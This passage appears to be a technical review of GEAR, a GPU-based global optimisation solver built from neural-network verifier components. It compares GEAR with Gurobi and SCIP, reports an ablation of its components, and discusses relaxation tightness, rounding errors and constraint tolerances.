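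In four more of the 22 problems, the task is to find the largest polygon whose corners are all within a given distance of each other. GEAR recognises the formula and applies a geometric theorem built in for this purpose. Zhou and colleagues disclose that this proof applies to only one family of problems in the benchmark. All four polygon problems are among the 16 that only GEAR solved, but these results are little evidence of how it would do on other formulas.

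On another six, the competing solver's point failed the constraint check. In five of these, it violated the constraints by 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, above the limit of 10⁻⁶. GEAR's points had violations of up to 9.9999994 × 10⁻⁷, just within the limit. These wins depend more on how strictly each solver enforces the tolerance than on the quality of its bounds.

Gurobi or SCIP solved 18 problems that GEAR did not solve, in a median time of 1.2 seconds. Sixteen of these contain many products of variables, as in models of water treatment. The LP relaxations that GEAR and Gurobi build for the whole box are about equally tight on these problems, but Gurobi then searches much faster. It processed 2,900 to 40,000 boxes per second, each with its own LP, compared with 1 to 207 for GEAR's LP-based search on the CPU.

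### From a verifier to a solver, one component at a time

Zhou and colleagues also started from a plain verifier pipeline and added GEAR's components in groups.

| Components | Allowed point found | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bound propagation, splitting and a gradient attack | 95 | 0 |
| + simplification and methods on the main processor | 480 | 219 |
| + search for allowed points on the graphics processor | 496 | 269 |
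| + bounds that include the constraints, and shrinking of boxes | 498 | 366 |
| + LP with auxiliary variables, and tighter lines and planes | 501 | 410 |
| + new splitting rule | 501 | 421 |

The plain pipeline solved none of the problems, partly because it discards the points that the gradient attack finds. The attack reached the best value on 56 of the 95 problems that have no constraints apart from the box. But a verifier only checks whether such a point violates a property. The pipeline did not keep the point for comparison, so it could not discard boxes whose lower bounds were above the point's value. The minimising mode of α,β-CROWN keeps its best point, so it might solve some of these 95 problems.

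After the third row, GEAR had found an optimal point for 471 problems but could prove optimality for only 269. The remaining components added 152 proofs but only seven optimal points. Among GEAR's methods on the graphics processor, including the constraints in the bounds and using them to shrink boxes gave the largest increase, 97 problems. These figures depend on the order of the rows, because a component added late can only solve problems that the earlier ones left unsolved.

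### Tightness per box against boxes per second

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on each box is looser than that of an LP with all of McCormick's planes. Linear bound propagation keeps only one lower and one upper plane for each product, and the choice can greatly affect the bound. For xy with x between −5 and −1 and y between −5 and −2, one of the two lower planes gives a minimum of −10 and the other gives 2, the exact minimum. GEAR compares the planes on every box and uses the better one.

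Even the best plane can be too weak when the same product appears twice. Suppose the problem is to minimise −xy subject to xy ≤ 1/4, with x and y between 0 and 1. The answer is −1/4. Linear bound propagation relaxes each occurrence of xy separately:

- The constraint becomes x + y − 1 ≤ 1/4, because xy ≥ x + y − 1.
- The objective becomes −x or −y, because xy is at most x and at most y. Either choice gives a lower bound of −1, and an equal mixture of the two gives −0.625.

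An LP with one auxiliary variable w for the product xy minimises −w subject to w ≤ 1/4, and its minimum is exactly −1/4. The separate relaxations allow xy to be 0.625 in the objective and 0.25 in the constraint at the same point.

Zhou and colleagues argue that speed makes up for the looser bounds, because a graphics processor can bound thousands of boxes in one step. The evidence is mixed. GEAR as tested also includes an LP with all of McCormick's planes, which runs on the main processor before the large search begins. GEAR solved 293 of its 421 problems at this early stage, and in 214 of these the LP and its own small search were the first to complete the proof. The other 128 problems went to the graphics processor, where half needed about 318 boxes or fewer and only five needed 100,000 or more.

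The version without this LP still solved 366 problems, so the faster, looser bounds often suffice. SCIP solved about as many and Gurobi solved many more, which suggests that GEAR needs both kinds of bound to solve the most problems.

A graphics processor does not always handle many more boxes, either. On one problem with square roots, GEAR bounded 3 million boxes without coming close to a proof. If it used the full 180 seconds, it processed about 17,000 boxes per second. Gurobi solved the same problem in 70 seconds with 830,000 boxes, or about 12,000 per second, so GEAR's slightly higher speed did not make up for its looser bounds. On problems with many products, GEAR passed the boxes left unfinished by its LP-based search to the graphics processor, which typically closed less than 1 per cent of the remaining gap.

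Other developers are trying to keep the tighter relaxations and still use a graphics processor. Gottlieb and Stuber (2025), in *GPU-Parallel Branch-and-Bound with Custom Kernels and Specialized PDLP*, generate McCormick relaxations on the graphics processor and solve the resulting LPs there too. In preliminary tests, their method computed the relaxations 10 to 100 times as fast as a version running on an ordinary processor. Slides from JuMP-dev (2026), a conference on optimisation software, list MAiNGO as using graphics processors since 2025 and EAGO, another global solver, since 2022. BARON and SCIP do not use them.

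### Rounding errors and the limits of GEAR's proofs

GEAR only partly controls rounding errors. When it turns the weights from an LP solver into a lower bound, it uses the same formula as Neumaier and Shcherbina and rounds the result down. It also guards against rounding errors before discarding a box because an LP appears to have no solution.

Other steps use ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. According to the appendices of Zhou and colleagues, these steps compute the lines and planes around each operation and the lower bounds from gradient ascent on the weights. Another method in 64-bit arithmetic bounds each term of the objective separately, and it was the first to complete the proof on 20 problems. For quadratic objectives, GEAR estimates the smallest curvature numerically and subtracts a small safety margin, so the bound is rigorous only if the margin is large enough. GEAR therefore belongs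 with BARON on the third of Kearfott's four levels. Errors in 64-bit arithmetic are usually far smaller than the 0.01 per cent gap allowed in the test, but a formula in which huge terms cancel could still produce a false bound.

GEAR also loosens every constraint by 10⁻⁶, much as dReal does with δ. Its lower bounds remain valid for the original problem, but the point it returns may slightly violate the original constraints. When minimising x subject to x ≥ 1/2, for example, it could return x = 0.4999991.

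Zhou and colleagues prove that GEAR eventually finishes, but the proof relies on assumptions that they have not established for their own program. One assumption is that the gradient search always finds a nearly optimal feasible point once a box is small enough. If the search fails, the lower bounds remain valid, but GEAR may never find a point good enough to close the gap.
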